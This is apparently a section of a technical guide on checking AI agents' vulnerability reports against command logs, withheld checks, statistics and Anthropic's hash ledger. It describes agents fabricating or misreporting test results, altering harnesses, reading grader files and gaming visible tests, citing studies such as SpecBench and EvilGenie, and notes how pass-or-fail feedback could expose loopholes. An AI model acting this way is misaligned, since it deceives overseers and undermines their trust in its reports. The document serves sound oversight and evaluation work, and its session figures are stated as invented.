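The comparison uses three documents: the agent's summary, a log of the commands it ran, and the pipeline's verdicts. The program that executes the agent's commands should write the log and store it where the agent cannot access it. For each claim in the summary, such as "the PoC crashed curl in 4 of 20 runs", the pipeline looks for the matching commands in the log and then for its own verdict on the claim.

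| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary reports a test, but the log has no matching command | A script or second agent ran it, and the log missed it | The agent made up the result | Logs of scripts and other agents |
| The summary reports success, but the logged run failed | A later run succeeded, or the agent misread the output | The agent misreported a failure | The last run of that PoC |
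| The PoC worked for the agent but not for the pipeline | The flaw is intermittent, or the claim omits a setting | The agent altered the program or the harness | Differences between the agent's copy and the original |
| The agent never got the PoC to work, but the pipeline confirmed it | The agent's own set-up was broken | The PoC exploits a loophole in the check | A full human audit |
| The log shows edits to the target that the summary omits | The agent added debugging output | The agent created the flaw | The edits themselves |

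When an exploit works only on the agent's machine, the agent has often made an honest mistake. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, after testing each PoC on a copy of the application they had set up themselves. Some of the flaws were exploitable only in a test environment, because production used different settings that the agents had missed.

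An omission is even weaker evidence of dishonesty, because summaries leave out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared summaries with command logs in 5,115 coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. When agents departed from their original plan, their summaries tended to be closer to the plan than their actions were. A summary is therefore a poor guide to the method an agent used, even if the results it reports are correct.

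Asking the agent about a gap in its report can help. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 4,799 questions about the state of the work to models that had read different parts of the record. A model with only the agent's reports answered 52.0% correctly, compared with 92.7% for one with the full record. The agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly, so they could usually supply what their reports had left out, but the pipeline still has to check their answers against the log.

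Fixed rules can find some kinds of tampering in a log without using the agent's summary. Thaman's benchmark, for example, flags any attempt to read the grader's private files. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, and found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs. That result is compatible with the rules missing an exploit in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. Among models that displayed their reasoning, 28% of the exploits had no explicit rationale, so a monitor that read only the reasoning could have missed them.

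Matching free text to a log is harder, and a language model may do it badly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, then judged 99 of the claims by hand. The model found support for 67% of them and the human reader for 36%. Yang and colleagues did better with a newer model and detailed instructions on what to compare. Their detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, the figures were 60% and 79%. They warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, so its real accuracy could be lower.

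A vulnerability pipeline can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring a structured summary. If each statement gives the claim's identifier, the command's number in the log, and the result, ordinary code can do most of the matching.

### An invented session

The following session and all its numbers are invented. An agent searches an image library for vulnerabilities, reports 200, and says it verified each one by running a PoC.

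| Stage | Remaining | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the summary | 200 | |
| The pipeline could test the claim | 180 | 20 with failed builds or missing files |
| The stated effect appeared | 130 | 50 with no effect |
| The effect also appeared without the agent's harness, and not with the control input | 100 | 30 caused by a faulty harness |
| Distinct flaws, grouped by trial patch | 60 | 40 duplicates |
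| Estimated real flaws after an audit | 54 | 6 |

The reviewers audit 30 of the 60 distinct flaws, chosen at random, and find that three are false. If the same share of the other 30 is false, 54 of the 60 are real. With 95% confidence, the true number is between 47 and 57. This range includes every total that would make three false findings in the sample unsurprising. It doesn't account for errors in grouping or errors by the reviewers.

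The pipeline may also have rejected real flaws. The reviewers audit 20 of the 80 claims that ran but failed a check, and find one real flaw. That suggests about four real flaws among the 80 claims, with a 95% range of 1 to 17. Some of these could duplicate flaws already counted, so the pipeline should report this estimate separately.

The log contains a PoC run for only 170 of the 200 claims, so the agent's statements that it had tested the other 30 are false. The pipeline still confirms six of those 30, which the agent had apparently worked out by reading the code. A score for finding flaws should give the agent credit for the six, and a separate score for reporting should count all 30 false statements.

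The corrected entry for this session would read "about 54 distinct flaws (47–57), from 200 claims, with 20 claims untested". The agent's own count was nearly four times that estimate.

### Spotting an unusual session

To decide which sessions need a closer look, the pipeline can compare each one with its usual results. If it normally confirms a share *p* of claims, then among *n* claims it should confirm *n* × *p* on average, with a standard deviation of

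√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)).

If 70% of claims are usually confirmed, a session with 40 claims should have about 28 confirmations, with a standard deviation of 2.9. A session with only 18 confirmations is about 3.4 standard deviations below that average. Chance alone would produce a result that low in fewer than one session in a thousand, so someone should investigate. A common threshold for investigating is more than three standard deviations from the average.

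| Claims | Expected confirmations | Standard deviation | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1.4 | 2 or fewer |
| 40 | 28 | 2.9 | 19 or fewer, or 37 or more |
| 100 | 70 | 4.6 | 56 or fewer, or 84 or more |
| 200 | 140 | 6.5 | 120 or fewer, or 160 or more |

The formula assumes that claims succeed or fail independently, but often they don't. If the 40 claims come in ten groups of four, and the claims in each group either all succeed or all fail, the standard deviation doubles to 5.8, and 18 confirmations is no longer unusual. In the invented session, the pipeline confirmed 100 of 180 tested claims, 4.2 standard deviations below the expected 126. But 30 of the failures came from one mistake by the agent, a faulty harness. Without them, the pipeline confirmed 100 of 150, close to the expected 105, so the agent was otherwise performing normally.

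The target software can also affect how many vulnerabilities an agent confirms. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested agents on software that contained decoys, code designed to look vulnerable. With the same budget, the agents confirmed 39–60% fewer real vulnerabilities, depending on the model, because they spent about 40% of their effort on decoys on average. The pipeline should therefore calculate the usual rate from sessions on similar software and set limits for the number of confirmed flaws as well as for the rate.

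### When the confirmation rate rises

An agent's confirmation rate may rise because the agent has improved, but also because it has moved to easier targets, stopped reporting anything doubtful, or learned what the checks accept. The number of distinct flaws helps to identify an agent that has only become more cautious, since that number will stay flat or fall while the rate rises.

To detect adaptation to the checks, the pipeline needs a withheld check, whose results never reach the agent or the people who tune it. This could be a second validator written by another team, or a harness the agent has never seen. The pipeline runs it on a random sample of confirmed claims. In an invented example, the share of claims that the ordinary checks confirm rises from 60% to 80%.

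| Per 100 claims | Before | After, if the agent improved | After, if it adapted to the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the ordinary checks | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Also passed the withheld check | 54 (90%) | 72 (90%) | 56 (70%) |

An agent that had adapted would produce hardly any more good claims than before, even though its confirmation rate had risen by 20 points. Running the withheld check on about 100 confirmed claims from each period would detect a drop in the pass rate from 90% to 70% about 95% of the time.

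*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 30 programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as sorting or joining tables in a database, while withheld tests combined those features. All the models scored close to 100% on the visible tests but differed widely on the withheld ones. Claude Code scored 43–48 points lower on the withheld tests than on the visible ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the expected answers to the visible tests. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

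Zhao and colleagues seem to go too far in treating the whole gap as a measure of gaming. A program written honestly but left incomplete would also pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that failing hidden tests is not by itself evidence of gaming. Passing them doesn't prove honesty either, since *EvilGenie* (2025) describes three cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 passed both visible and withheld tests with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem. A lower score on the withheld check is a reason to read the claims that failed it.

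### Anthropic's ledger of hashes

Outsiders find it harder to check an account, because the finder can't publish details of a flaw that attackers could still use. When Carlini and colleagues announced their Mythos results in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws had not been patched. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify, so they published hashes of several reports and exploits. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

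Anthropic now writes a report on each of thousands of findings and publishes a hash of the whole document. Each report follows a fixed format that includes the affected version, the location of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a hash of the PoC. Once the disclosure period ends, anyone can download the report, compute its hash and compare it with the published one. The format has to be exact because one extra space would change the hash.

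A matching hash proves that the document hasn't changed since the hash was published. Anthropic can't, without detection, add a detail that someone else discovered later or lower a severity rating that turned out to be embarrassing. If an outside firm revises its rating, the new rating appears beside the original.

The hash doesn't prove that the finding is true. A report of a nonexistent overflow has just as valid a hash as a report of a real one, so the reader still has to run the PoC once the document is public.

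The commitment date doesn't prove that the hash existed on that day. According to Anthropic, the dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Firm evidence of a date requires a copy of the ledger saved at the time or a timestamp from an independent service. This can matter when several people find the same flaw. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, noticed several findings for which the patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report to the maintainers, who may have found those flaws independently. A hash with an independent date could establish whether Anthropic had written up the finding before the patch was public.

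By design, the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so nobody can use it to calculate how often the models are wrong. A company that wants to prove its agent's confirmation rate would have to publish a hash of every claim before checking any of them. It should add a random string to each claim before hashing, since a hash doesn't hide text that someone can guess.

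Even so, a public ledger lets outsiders notice missed deadlines. About three weeks after the ledger appeared, Garrity counted ten undisclosed findings past Anthropic's 90-day limit, and 168 more were due to reach it in the next month. By November, Anthropic had published details of many more findings.

### How much to tell the agent

Feedback helps an agent repair its claims and abandon bad leads, but it can also reveal how the check works.

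| Feedback | How it helps | What it reveals about the check |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up errors, such as a failed build | The agent can repair a true claim | Almost nothing |
| The target's output and any crash report | The agent can debug its PoC | Little, since it could run the software itself |
| Pass or fail | The agent knows when to stop | A little each time, so many attempts can expose a loophole |
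| The condition that failed | The agent can fix that exact problem | What a false claim needs to imitate |

How much a pass-or-fail answer reveals depends on the check. In Oke and colleagues' system, the agent learns only whether its evidence matches a planted secret, which is safe if the secret is random. But with a timing check, an agent could vary the length of the pause until it found the shortest one that passes.

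For patches, Chin and colleagues allow much more feedback. Their platform lets an agent repeatedly rebuild the program, re-run the PoC and run the regression tests while it works. Rebuilding uses the agent's own allowance of processor time and memory, which discourages blind trial and error. This much feedback is reasonable while the agent is working, as long as the final verdict also depends on inputs and tests the agent has never seen.

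Feedback on the agent's summaries carries a similar risk. Yang and colleagues warn that training an agent against an imperfect detector of false statements may teach it to evade the detector. It may also teach the agent to write less, since a summary with no claims has no false ones. They suggest testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same score for the work, and the accurate report should get the best score for reporting.

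Most pipelines can sensibly return set-up errors and the target's output to the agent immediately, hold back pass-or-fail verdicts until the session ends if they affect the agent's score, and never reveal the results of the withheld check. The pipeline will then miss some real flaws that the agent could have demonstrated with a better explanation of what went wrong. The pipeline's owner can estimate how many by giving full explanations in a few unscored sessions and comparing the number of flaws that audits confirm in those sessions with the number in ordinary ones.
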